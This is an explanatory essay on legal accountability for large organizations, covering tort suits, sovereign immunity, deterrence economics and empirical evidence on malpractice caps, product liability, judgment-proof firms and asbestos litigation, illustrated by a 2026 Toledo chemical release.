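# Lawsuits, sovereign immunity and other ways to hold powerful institutions to account

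## What are the ways to hold a large organization to account?

Accountability means that a person or an organization has to answer to someone else for its conduct. It matters most for large organizations, because a big company or a government department can do harm on a scale that few individuals could, and the people it harms can rarely get answers on their own. Societies have developed several ways to hold such organizations to account. Victims can sue for money, agencies can impose fines, and prosecutors can bring charges. Licensing offices, inspectors and auditors try to catch problems before anyone gets hurt. Voters, parliaments and the press also help hold organizations to account by political means.

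*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly enough to check against a real case, whereas in political speech the word can mean almost anything good about government. In this definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can question that account and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined career. The consequences need only be possible, so a court that clears a defendant has still held it to account. They also don't have to come from the forum itself. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, often cannot punish, but a parliament that reads their reports can put pressure on the minister.

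Openness alone does not make an organization accountable. A company that posts its safety records online informs the public, but no one in particular has to read them or can make the company answer questions about them, and the company may face no consequences if the records are bad.

### Why large organizations are hard to pin down

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say whose decision it was. Bovens explains how this happens. A policy passes through committees and desks at several levels. Newcomers follow existing practice, or what they take to be existing practice, add a few ideas of their own, and often leave before those ideas take effect or turn out badly.

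Everyone involved can also say that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway. Thompson (2017) rejects this familiar excuse in *Designing Responsibility*. If it clears one person, it clears all the others too, and then nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. Thompson thinks investigators could trace individual fault much further than they usually try to, but he concedes that all the individual wrongs added together still look small beside an oil spill or a financial crisis.

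Investigators sometimes choose not to assign individual blame. The commission that studied why the US government failed to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and read top-secret documents, but declined to judge any individual official. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson objects that a report that doesn't identify individual fault is a poor guide for whoever has to fix the organization.

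An outside judge also starts out dependent on the organization for information. The evidence of whether a gauge was faulty, and who had warned about it, is in the organization's files and the memories of its staff. Thompson adds that knowledge of bad patterns that have not yet caused trouble comes largely from working inside.

The employee who makes a mistake also seldom pays for it. Few employees could afford to compensate the victims of a serious accident, so victims seek money from the employer, and the firm, its insurer or the taxpayer pays. Contino and Kuersten (2023) explain in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* that Congress has shielded US federal employees from personal liability for wrongs they commit within the scope of their jobs, and that a standing fund pays victims who win.

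Courts mostly avoid the problem of many hands by treating the organization as a single actor. As Bovens notes, this spares them from having to establish which official did what. That is a large practical advantage, but it is somewhat unfair, because a penalty on an organization also falls on the people in it who did nothing wrong.

### A lawsuit from injury to payment

Most suits of this kind are tort suits. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue, usually for money.

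On the evening of October 20, 2026, a storage tank at an M.C. Tank Transport terminal in Toledo, Ohio, began to vent glycidyl methacrylate, an ingredient of resins and coatings. The authorities told everyone within a mile to leave, and later told everyone within three miles, about 50,000 people, to stay indoors. On October 23, a resident and a fencing and landscaping firm sued the company, its parent and the plant manager, seeking to represent other affected residents and businesses, according to WOWO's *Toledo Chemical Leak Lawsuit Seeks Class-Action Status, Alleges Safety Failures*. More suits followed. The plaintiffs have yet to prove any of their claims in court.

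One of those claims is negligence, which means liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff ordinarily has to prove four things, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out:

- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff some level of care. A firm that stores a hazardous chemical near houses would ordinarily owe the neighbors reasonable care.
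- Breach: the defendant fell below that level. The Toledo plaintiffs allege that the tank held too little of the inhibitor that stops the chemical from reacting, and that staff did not properly control its temperature and pressure.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two is direct enough. Defendants typically answer only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen.
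- Harm: the plaintiff suffered an injury of a kind that the law recognizes.

The Toledo claims differ most in how strongly they can show causation and harm. Someone whose eyes stung on the night of the release has a fairly simple case to make. Someone who develops cancer in fifteen years would have to show that this chemical, at the dose they breathed, caused it, and the defense could point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency reported no air readings above its screening levels (Hartman, *Eight Toledo Residents Sue Tank Company Over 48-Hour Chemical Release*). Businesses that lost revenue because of the evacuation face a different obstacle. Courts have generally been reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, where the plaintiff suffered no injury or property damage.

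The plaintiffs also claim strict liability, which is liability for harm even when the defendant took reasonable care. Negligence is the usual rule. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives (Shavell, 2005, *Liability for Accidents*), but they also apply it to sellers of defective products. The judge, not the jury, would decide whether storing this chemical counts as "abnormally dangerous", according to the law professor Gabriel Weil in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. If the judge said yes, perfect maintenance records would not protect the company from liability. The plaintiffs lose little by pleading both negligence and strict liability.

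Toledo's mayor blamed the release on an employee who got the tank's temperature wrong during a transfer. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in their work. If the mayor is right and the worker was careless, the company owes the victims whatever the worker owes them, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Shavell notes that the victim also may not have to prove which employee did it, which helps with the problem of many hands. Eight residents who sued in November separately alleged that the parent company provided poor training and oversight despite a history of federal safety citations. That claim concerns the parent's own negligence, so it does not depend on vicarious liability.

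A suit starts when the plaintiff files a complaint and delivers it to the defendant. In federal court, where one of the Toledo class actions is pending, the defendant generally has 21 days to answer. It can also ask the judge to dismiss the case, for instance by arguing that the complaint describes nothing the law treats as a wrong.

If the court doesn't dismiss the case, discovery begins. Each side has to hand over relevant documents, and lawyers question witnesses under oath, as U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* describes. The Toledo plaintiffs could then see the tank's temperature logs and whatever the staff wrote to each other that night. Discovery does more than any other part of a lawsuit to give outsiders information that only insiders had, but that information does not automatically reach the public. Journalists have no right to attend the questioning, and the evidence the two sides exchange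 is not part of the trial record, according to a guide for reporters from U.S. Courts.

After discovery either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the important facts are not in dispute. Far more cases end by such rulings or by settlement, in which the defendant typically pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the suit, than by a verdict. Federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 30, 2025, and 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, by the count in U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. The share in 1990 was 4.3%, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. One huge category of personal injury cases, 162,125 of them, pulls the recent figure down, but without it the share would still be only about 0.6%, and the number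 of trials has itself fallen by more than four fifths. (State courts, where the first Toledo suits are, keep separate figures.)

A settlement can fall short of accountability in Bovens's sense. It can impose consequences without a judgment on the organization's conduct, and because the terms often stay secret, the public may get no explanation either.

When a case goes to trial, the plaintiff has to convince the jury that the claims are more likely true than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. One such case followed a 2013 explosion at the Williams Olefins chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, which killed two workers and left 167 people reporting injuries, according to EHS Today's *Four Workers Awarded $16 Million by Jury*. The suit took more than three years to reach a jury. The Williams companies conceded liability the day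 before the trial, but SABIC, a Saudi petrochemical firm that owned a sixth of the plant, still denied any connection to the explosion. The jury found all the defendants negligent, put 16% of the fault on SABIC and awarded four workers $16.1 million, or $18.5 million with interest, according to LexisNexis' *Workers Injured in Chemical Plant Explosion Obtain 30 Million Verdicts* (2016). A court can therefore divide fault among several organizations by percentage without deciding how much of it belongs to each person inside them. Whether a victim can then collect the whole sum from any one defendant, or only each defendant's share, varies by state.

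Damages come in two main kinds. Compensatory damages compensate for the victim's loss. In Toledo they might cover hospital bills and lost wages, which are easy to count, and pain and suffering, which a jury has to put a number on. Punitive damages, which are exceptional, go beyond the loss to punish the defendant and deter others. Weil says that current law requires malice or recklessness before a jury can award them, which is one reason it matters that the Toledo plaintiffs allege recklessness as well as ordinary carelessness. The US Constitution also limits how large punitive damages can be relative to the compensatory award.

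### Tools that act after harm and tools that act before it

A damages suit normally has to wait until somebody is hurt. Fines and prosecutions also respond to something already done, either a broken rule or a crime, but the state can fine an organization for breaking a rule before anyone is injured. The state brings both kinds of action and usually keeps the money, and the amounts may bear little relation to the damage. After a fire at the BioLab chemical plant in Conyers, Georgia, in September 2024, the company faced fines of more than $61,000, while one insurer sued it for $20 million, according to WSB-TV's *2 deputies, 1 Conyers resident sue BioLab, alleging lung injuries*. Prosecution adds the threat of prison for individuals, but it is a weak tool against governments. When Bovens wrote in 2007, most European countries accepted criminal liability for companies, but only Norway, Denmark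 and Ireland accepted it for both central and local government.

Unlike a verdict, other tools can be used before harm is done. A licence allows an organization to operate only if it meets certain conditions. Inspectors visit to check whether it follows the rules. Auditors, who come from outside the unit they examine, review its records or conduct and report what they find. An inspector who measured the inhibitor in the Toledo tank on October 19 might have prevented the episode.

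But the inspector would have had to know what level was safe, and needing such knowledge is the usual weakness of acting in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with safety regulation on four points. Regulation looks better where the authorities understand the risk better than the firm does, where the firm could not pay for the harm it might cause, or where victims might never sue. Lawsuits have the advantage on administrative cost, because legal costs mostly arise only when something has gone wrong. In Shavell's analysis, neither tool is reliable alone, since regulators lack knowledge and some injurers escape paying. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using the two together is generally best.

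Regulators usually act before harm occurs and courts after, but courts can also help prevent it. A court can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and a neighbor who gets one in time may prevent an accident. The prospect of a suit can also prevent harm, to the extent that a firm takes more care because it expects to pay.

### Sovereign immunity and the two meanings of "waiver"

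Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. In the United States, it kept people injured by federal employees from suing the federal government until 1946, when Congress consented to certain kinds of lawsuits in the Federal Tort Claims Act.

Lawyers call that consent a waiver of immunity. It is easy to confuse with a liability waiver, which does nearly the opposite. In a waiver of immunity, the government gives up its own protection from lawsuits, which lets victims sue. A liability waiver is a law or an agreement that removes victims' right to sue or caps what they can collect, often in exchange for something.

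US federal law contains both. Suppose the Toledo tank had belonged to a federal agency, and a federal employee had overheated it while doing their job. The neighbors could sue the United States within the limits of the 1946 act, which waived the government's immunity, but they could not sue the employee, because Congress has taken away that right.

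## How does the threat of lawsuits change what a corporation does?

Whatever M.C. Tank Transport pays the people of Toledo for the chemical release could change what other companies do, because everyone who stores a reactive chemical near houses will learn something about what a release costs. Lawyers and economists call this deterrence, the effect of expected penalties or payments on how carefully people and organizations act.

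Much of the modern theory starts with Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. On this view, some accidents are not worth preventing because prevention would cost more than the accidents themselves. Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal judge, argued in the 1970s that judges had long decided negligence cases roughly this way without using the language of economics. Shavell then worked out mathematically how a firm that wants to keep its costs down would respond to different liability rules.

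### The Hand formula and a worked example

Posner's central example was an opinion that Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore, and it sank. The court had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving nobody aboard. Hand put the question as algebra. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss that the accident would cause, then the owner is at fault for skipping the precaution when

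B < P × L

Most precautions make an accident less likely without ruling it out, so the relevant comparison is between a precaution's cost and how much it reduces expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size).

Suppose a chemical plant has a 3% chance each year of an accident that would do $200 million of harm to its neighbors. A better cooling system would cost $2 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. This would reduce the expected harm from $6 million a year to $2 million, a saving of twice what the system costs. Under the Hand formula, the plant's owner owes its neighbors this precaution.

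Suppose a safety system costs a firm $2 million a year and cuts the expected harm to its neighbors from $6 million a year to $2 million. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes will buy the system without a court order, because its expected payments fall by $4 million. But suppose only 40% of such harms lead to payment, because some victims don't sue, some can't prove what made them ill, and some firms run out of money first. The system then cuts the firm's expected payments from $2.4 million to $0.8 million. That saving of $1.6 million is less than the system costs, so the firm doesn't buy it, and the neighbors bear $4 million a year of expected harm that it would have prevented. In this example, the firm stops buying the system once the chance of payment drops below one half.

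One remedy is to divide the damages by the chance that the firm has to pay them. Here that means dividing $200 million by 0.4, so a firm that has to pay would owe $500 million. Its expected payment per accident is then 40% of that, or $200 million, which makes the cooling system worth buying again. The extra $300 million makes up for the cases in which firms escape payment, and doesn't depend on how badly the firm behaved. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky, an economist at Stanford, developed this argument in a 1998 article on punitive damages.

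US law doesn't follow this formula. Because punitive damages require malice or recklessness, an ordinarily careless firm pays only for the victim's loss, however often such firms escape liability. To apply the formula, a court would also have to estimate how often they escape it, and the resulting multiplier can be very large. Engstrom (2015), in Jotwell's *Big Data and Deterrence*, reports that only around 2% of patients injured by medical negligence sue, and that one in six claims with merit receives nothing. If both figures are right, the multiplier for medical negligence would be about 60.

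### Negligence, strict liability and how much a firm does

The arithmetic above assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the firm meets its duty by buying the cooling system and owes nothing even if an accident still happens. If it doesn't buy the system, it is liable. With a 40% chance of payment, going without the system costs an expected $2.4 million and buying it costs $2 million, so the firm buys it. A negligence rule can therefore still lead firms to take precautions when enforcement often fails, because taking one precaution removes all of the firm's liability.

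A requirement to prove causation can undo this advantage. A third of the accidents at the careless plant would have happened even with the better system. If a court can identify these accidents, the firm owes nothing for them, its expected payments without the system drop back to $1.6 million, and it again prefers to take the risk.

A finding of negligence also depends on what the court knows. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, give the example of a soft drink bottler. How fast a factory cools new bottles affects how likely they are to crack later, but a judge may not know this, and so would never find the wrong rate negligent. Under strict liability, the bottler pays for the cracked bottles whether or not it was negligent, so it has a reason to find the right rate itself.

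Strict liability and negligence differ most in how they affect the amount of dangerous activity. A plant with the better cooling system still does $2 million a year of expected harm. The firm bears that cost under strict liability, but under negligence the neighbors bear it if the firm was careful. If the plant earns $1.5 million a year before counting accidents, a fully liable owner will close or move it under strict liability. Under negligence, the owner can keep running it at a net loss to society of $500,000 a year. This is the main economic argument for applying strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. The main argument against it is that victims also need a reason to take care, so courts often reduce or refuse payment to victims who were careless too.

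When the victims are the firm's own customers, the price of the product can do some of this work. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), a widget costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm to its average buyer. Buyers who know this treat the price as $11 and need no help from the law. A buyer who thinks the harm is only 75 cents, and who values the widget at $10.85, will buy it for $10 and end up 15 cents worse off. If the maker is liable, it has to charge $11, and that buyer stays away. The benefit is larger the more buyers misjudge the risk. (In practice the maker's legal costs go into the price as well, and then some people who should buy the widget don't.)

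### How the threat gets inside the firm

The threat of damages influences a company partly because its managers already compare their options in money. When they decide whether to spend $2 million on a better cooling system or on something else, they can count expected payments to victims in dollars, just as they count wages and steel. The firm can then make the right choice even if none of its managers cares about the neighbors.

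Vicarious liability gives the employer a reason to prevent its employees' mistakes. The employer decides how to hire, train and supervise them, and it saves money by spending more on these as long as each additional dollar reduces claims by more than a dollar.

Most firms insure against part of the risk of being sued, which can strengthen or weaken their incentive to prevent harm. An insurer has its own reason to prevent harm, because it pays the claims. It can charge more to cover a badly run plant, send an engineer to inspect it before renewing the policy, or refuse coverage until the owner fixes the relief valves. Because it handles claims from many similar plants, it may know more about what goes wrong than any one owner does. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, built its business on inspecting the boilers it insured. Insurers that work this way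 are in effect private regulators, but they lose money if they set the wrong standard.

But an insurer that charges everyone the same removes the client's reason to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard. American doctors are close to this position because, as Engstrom notes, a doctor's own claims record typically doesn't affect the premium. Insurers can limit the problem by making the client pay the first part of any loss.

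A lawsuit can lower a publicly traded company's share price years before a verdict, because investors who expect the company to pay out a large sum will pay less for its shares as soon as they hear about the suit. The owners then lose money, and so do managers whose pay depends on the share price. This does little to prevent harm that takes decades to appear, because the managers who caused it may have sold their shares and retired by then.

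Lawsuits also inform people outside the court. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) argue in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that reporters sometimes need a lawsuit to discover the story behind a dangerous product, and that the lawsuit itself can be news that alerts buyers and regulators. A firm may then fear lost sales more than damages. Secret settlements keep this information from the public, so John Graham, a risk researcher who studied car safety and liability, recommended forbidding them in product cases.

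In a 1983 study that Goldberg and Zipursky cite, George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives of large firms and found that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did. The executives often couldn't tell what the law required them to change, though. Interviews are also weak evidence that liability makes products safer. Polinsky and Shavell point out that two national surveys of companies about product liability, taken in 1986 and 1987, had markedly different results, and that neither measured accidents.

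### Hospitals after caps on damages

To find out whether liability prevents injuries, researchers look for places where liability changed but little else did. American medicine has supplied many examples, because over the last fifty years states worried about the cost of malpractice suits have limited them in various ways. The best-studied limit is a cap on noneconomic damages, which are payments for pain, suffering and similar losses. A cap makes each successful claim cheaper for the defendant, so if deterrence works, care should get worse after a state adopts one.

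Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that hospitals had more preventable mishaps after states capped malpractice damages. They compared the change in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with the change over the same years in 26 states that adopted none, which removes the effect of anything happening to hospitals everywhere. They measured mishaps with 22 safety indicators from a federal health agency, including objects left inside patients after surgery and bloodstream infections from catheters. According to Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, these mishaps rose by 16% after the caps, while malpractice payouts per physician fell by 31%.

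Hospital mishaps increased gradually, both the kinds that often lead to lawsuits and the kinds that rarely do, but deaths did not rise. "Hospitals make more mistakes, but they're not bad enough to kill you," Bernard Black told Relias Media, a publisher for hospital risk managers.

It is a little surprising that caps had any effect, because doctors pay little of the cost of malpractice themselves. Part of the explanation may be that hospitals make many of the important decisions, such as how much to spend on infection control, and Black suggests that they invest less in safety when the threat of lawsuits recedes. Black also suggests that doctors, without being more careless, may take on riskier procedures once a bad outcome costs less. Five states is a small number, and the two researchers concede that some other change in those states could be responsible. The indicators also come from billing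 records, which miss many injuries.

Most other studies of malpractice have not found this effect. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater liability, at least in its present form, was not associated with better care. Of the twelve studies that used measures such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction, seven found no link and five found one in some of their analyses.

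Two objections to this review have some force. Sage and Underhill warned in an accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), that the review pooled legal changes, some of them subtle, with quite different measures such as claims and premiums, which may have biased the result toward finding no effect. Needleman, who was arguing for a change to California's cap, adds that a small study of rare events can easily miss a real effect. By Needleman's reading, the estimates for tort reform in all but one of the studies leaned toward worse care under weaker liability, even where they were not statistically significant.

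The newest and broadest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), concludes instead that caps reduce the amount of treatment without generally making patients worse off. It covers more than 100 findings and was funded by a hospital association. For care other than childbirth, the stronger studies of caps that it lists mostly report null results, but two results show improvement and two show deterioration. One deterioration is Zabinski and Black's finding, and the other is a rise in deaths from medical and surgical complications. Courtemanche and Garuccio caution that a null result can mean either that caps had no effect or that the study was too imprecise to detect one.

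Courtemanche and Garuccio think that doctors respond to the threat of lawsuits, and that much of this response is defensive medicine, meaning tests and treatments ordered mainly to avoid blame. They note that doctors order fewer tests for active-duty patients on military bases, who cannot sue them. Liability could therefore change behavior a great deal but do little for safety, because the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit is not always the best way to prevent an injury.

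What the law requires may matter more than how much defendants have to pay. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) studied states that changed the standard of care they expected of doctors. Treatment seems to have improved where the new standard was higher, and Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the gains came in areas where care had been poor. Frakes and Jena found no sign that care got worse where states arguably lowered the standard, possibly because doctors who have learned a better way of working keep using it.

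Together, the hospital studies suggest that liability probably prevents some non-fatal injuries. But the best evidence for this is one study of five states, and the 16% is not a general measure of how well lawsuits deter.

### Road deaths and other accidents

Car accidents offer another test. From the 1970s many places adopted no-fault insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and give up some or all of their right to sue the other driver. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They estimated that the reduction in liability under no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. (A summary of their work, NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, puts it at about 10%.)

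The same study found that more drivers buying insurance also led to more deaths, as moral hazard would predict. *On the Road Again*, a later study of 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states raised the minimum amount of cover drivers must buy.

By Engstrom's count, researchers had tried nearly a dozen times by 2015 to measure the effect of no-fault on deaths, and their results conflict. Some found a marked increase in New Zealand and Quebec, where no-fault replaced lawsuits entirely, but others found no effect in US states. Drivers are also a poor stand-in for corporations. They risk their own lives when they drive badly, and few of them think about tort law while driving, whereas large companies employ lawyers and accountants to think about it. An effect on drivers would therefore suggest an effect on companies, but finding none would be only weak evidence that lawsuits don't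 change what companies do.

Several studies find that more liability leads to more deaths. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd reported in 2007 that product liability increases accidental deaths because it raises the price of goods and services that keep people safe, so people buy fewer of them. Randy Nelson and James Drews found the same effect in small aircraft a year later. Strict liability made new planes more expensive, so pilots kept flying old ones, which crash more. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) argues that liability can also discourage safer new products. A new product may be safer overall than the one it replaces but carry an unfamiliar risk, and if courts are harder on unfamiliar risks than on familiar ones, firms have a reason not to sell it.

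These results are consistent with the theory, because a firm that pays for the harm its product does, but collects nothing for the harm it prevents, will sell too little of a product that saves lives. It is hard to say how often this loss outweighs the gain from extra care. Polinsky and Shavell cite both studies in support of their argument, but note that Mark Geistfeld has criticized Rubin and Shepherd's.

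### Do customers need product liability?

The dispute over this evidence is sharpest for product liability, the liability of manufacturers for harm their products do to customers. In *The Uneasy Case*, Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability isn't worth having for many widely sold products. They accept that the threat of lawsuits would make a firm more careful if it had no other reason to be, but they argue that firms usually have other reasons. Customers avoid products they believe to be dangerous, and regulators set standards for cars, drugs, aircraft and toys. Carmakers, for instance, were fitting electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids and rollovers, before the government required it, because buyers wanted it. So only the extra safety that liability produces should count in its favor.

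To find out how much it adds, they look at three products for which lawsuits multiplied in the 1970s and 1980s:

- Small aircraft. The industry's spending on claims and legal defense rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The fatal accident rate had been falling since 1950, and after 1970 it fell more slowly than before.
- Cars. Graham found no measurable effect of liability on road deaths between 1950 and 1988. In five detailed case studies, including the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tanks, Graham judged that liability had sometimes hastened a safety improvement but was never necessary for one.
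- The vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Suits against its makers went from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, and the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

They compare these small or invisible benefits with the legal bills. The two sides together spend more than a dollar on the dispute for every dollar that victims of product accidents receive.

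Goldberg and Zipursky, both law professors, reply that markets and regulators have weaknesses too, and that Polinsky and Shavell barely weigh them. Customers may learn of a danger only after it has hurt many people. Defective Firestone tires probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Regulators are short of money, depend on companies for information and bend to political pressure. Even if liability and regulation duplicated each other, that would not settle which to cut.

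Their most important objection is that all three sets of studies examine a period when the law moved from negligence to a stricter rule for defective products, and none examines a world in which customers cannot sue at all. A study could show that the stricter rule added nothing without showing what would happen if the older liability for negligence disappeared as well.

Polinsky and Shavell replied that their critics had misrepresented their position, since they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They also called the objection about negligence implausible, because if the fear of negligence suits had made firms take precautions, the fear of stricter liability should have made them take more, and accident rates should have dropped. They noted that Goldberg and Zipursky had cited no study in which product liability reduced accidents.

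This last point is fair, but the argument before it is weaker than it looks. Firms tend to take the cheapest and most effective precautions first. If negligence law had already pushed them into those, a later rise in lawsuits might have added very little safety, yet removing liability altogether could still make products much less safe. The studies could also miss a real effect, because if defects cause only a small share of all accidents, even a large improvement in defective products would barely change the total. The evidence supports Polinsky and Shavell's claim that the growth of product liability did not make these products measurably safer, but it is much weaker evidence about how safe they would be with no liability.

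Polinsky and Shavell think that a system as expensive as product liability needs a demonstrated benefit, and they leave fairness out of their calculation. Goldberg and Zipursky doubt that any body of law could pass the test that product liability supposedly failed. They also think that a person injured by a defective product should be able to hold its maker to account, whatever the effect on accident rates.

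However, neither side doubts the value of lawsuits by people who never bought anything from the company that hurt them. Polinsky and Shavell say the case for liability is stronger for such people, such as fishermen after an oil spill or homeowners near a chemical plant that explodes. The people of Toledo are in this position. They had to stay indoors, but they weren't customers of M.C. Tank Transport, so they couldn't respond by taking their business elsewhere as its unaffected customers could.

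### Has liability worked reasonably well against corporations?

Defenders of the tort system often say it has worked reasonably well against corporations, and for deterrence that is a defensible judgment about cases in which the harm shows up quickly, its source is clear, the victims can sue and the company can pay. In those cases the reasoning behind the $200 million example is hard to fault, and companies have the staff to do the arithmetic. But the claim rests more on that reasoning than on measurement. The studies above cover patients, drivers and buyers of products, and none of them measures whether liability prevents explosions, leaks or spills, where, in theory, it should matter most. Where researchers have measured the effects of liability, they have found modest benefits, no detectable effect or harm.

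The system does worse at compensating victims. Goldberg and Zipursky, who defend it, describe a driver called Jones whose defective brakes cause a crash with $100,000 in financial losses, of which insurance covers $30,000. In an outcome they consider realistic, Jones settles quickly for $60,000, of which the lawyer takes $20,000 and the insurer takes back $10,000. Jones keeps $30,000 and is still $40,000 short.

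## When does a corporation escape paying for the harm it causes?

Soon after the crash, Jones could name the company that made the brakes, and the company had money. Victims of larger harms often lack one of these advantages. The firm may own too little to pay them, their illness may take forty years to appear, or they may be unable to show whose product caused it. Each of these problems also makes the threat of a lawsuit a weaker deterrent.

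### Firms that own less than they could owe

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how this changes a firm's behavior. In the chemical plant example, a $2 million cooling system cuts the yearly chance of a $200 million accident from 3% to 1%. If the victims always sue and win but the firm owns only $50 million, an accident costs the firm $50 million and the victims bear the other $150 million. The cooling system then reduces the firm's expected losses by only 2% of $50 million, or $1 million a year, so the firm won't spend $2 million on the system.

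Under the Hand formula, a precaution that costs B and lowers the probability of an accident by d is worth taking when B < d × L, where L is the harm the accident would cause. But a firm whose assets A are smaller than L compares B with d × A. In this example, it buys the system only if it owns more than $100 million. A firm with $50 million would still buy a $500,000 valve that worked equally well, so being judgment-proof weakens deterrence but doesn't remove it.

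The problem is less severe under negligence, because a firm that buys the system owes nothing if an accident still happens. The firm compares the system's $2 million price with an expected loss of 3% of its assets, so it buys the system once it owns about $67 million. (This assumes that a careless firm pays even for accidents that the system would not have prevented.) A firm with $50 million skips the system under either rule.

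Larger awards don't help when a firm can't pay them. Dividing damages by a 40% chance of payment raises a $200 million award to $500 million, but a firm with only $50 million loses $50 million either way. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, points out that economists had often failed to distinguish firms that escape because nobody identifies them from firms that escape because they can't pay. The distinction matters because increasing damages this way can correct only for the first problem.

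Such a firm is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. Without the cooling system, full coverage would cost at least $6 million a year, while going uninsured costs the firm an expected $1.5 million. Three quarters of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The firms whose neighbors most need them to be insured therefore have the least reason to buy coverage.

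### Limited liability and thinly funded subsidiaries

Shareholders can normally lose only what they invested in a company, a rule called limited liability. It encourages people to invest in businesses they don't run, but it also lets a rich company choose how much to put at risk. A parent with $1 billion can put its most dangerous plant in a subsidiary with $50 million. The subsidiary can leave even less for accident victims by paying out its profits or by borrowing against its property, since lenders with a claim on the property collect first.

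The New York case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) shows how far owners can limit their liability by dividing a business among several corporations. William Carlton owned shares in ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. When one of the taxis badly injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court held that the company's lack of money and minimal insurance were not enough to make Carlton personally liable.

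There is reasonably good evidence that this protection changes behavior. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to make parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution. Finance researchers Pat Akey and Ian Appel later estimated that affected subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control.

Lawmakers can require firms to carry insurance. An insurer that can check for the cooling system would charge the $50 million firm about $6 million a year without the system and $2 million with it, so the firm would buy the system. But if the insurer can't observe how careful the firm is, Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can make things worse, because the firm no longer risks even its $50 million. So insurance should work better for equipment, which an inspector can check, than for how well a firm trains its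 staff. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post bonds or other financial guarantees. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records.

A minimum capital rule instead keeps out firms that own too little. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such a rule is crude, since it may exclude a small firm that could easily have covered the expected harm of its business. For example, a plant with a very small chance of doing several million dollars of damage may have an expected harm of just $100,000.

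Courts can also "pierce the corporate veil" and make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary caused. This helps if the parent has money and controls the subsidiary, but judges rarely do it without something close to fraud or a sham company. Directors and managers are liable for wrongs they personally commit, though few could pay for a disaster. Shavell argues for criminal liability where monetary penalties fail, because prison is a threat even to people with no assets. However, prison is expensive for society.

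### Asbestos and harm that appears decades later

A company that was rich when it caused harm can also be unable to pay by the time its victims fall ill. Asbestos, once common in insulation and brake linings, causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after a person breathes in the fibers. Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker, handled asbestos from 1936 to 1969. He died before a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturers in 1973.

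The ruling helped start the longest mass litigation in American history. By the end of 2002 about 730,000 people had filed claims, according to the research organization RAND, and only about 42 cents of each dollar that defendants and insurers spent had reached them. The rest went mostly to lawyers on both sides. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. By 2011 about 100 companies had filed for bankruptcy at least partly because of asbestos, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

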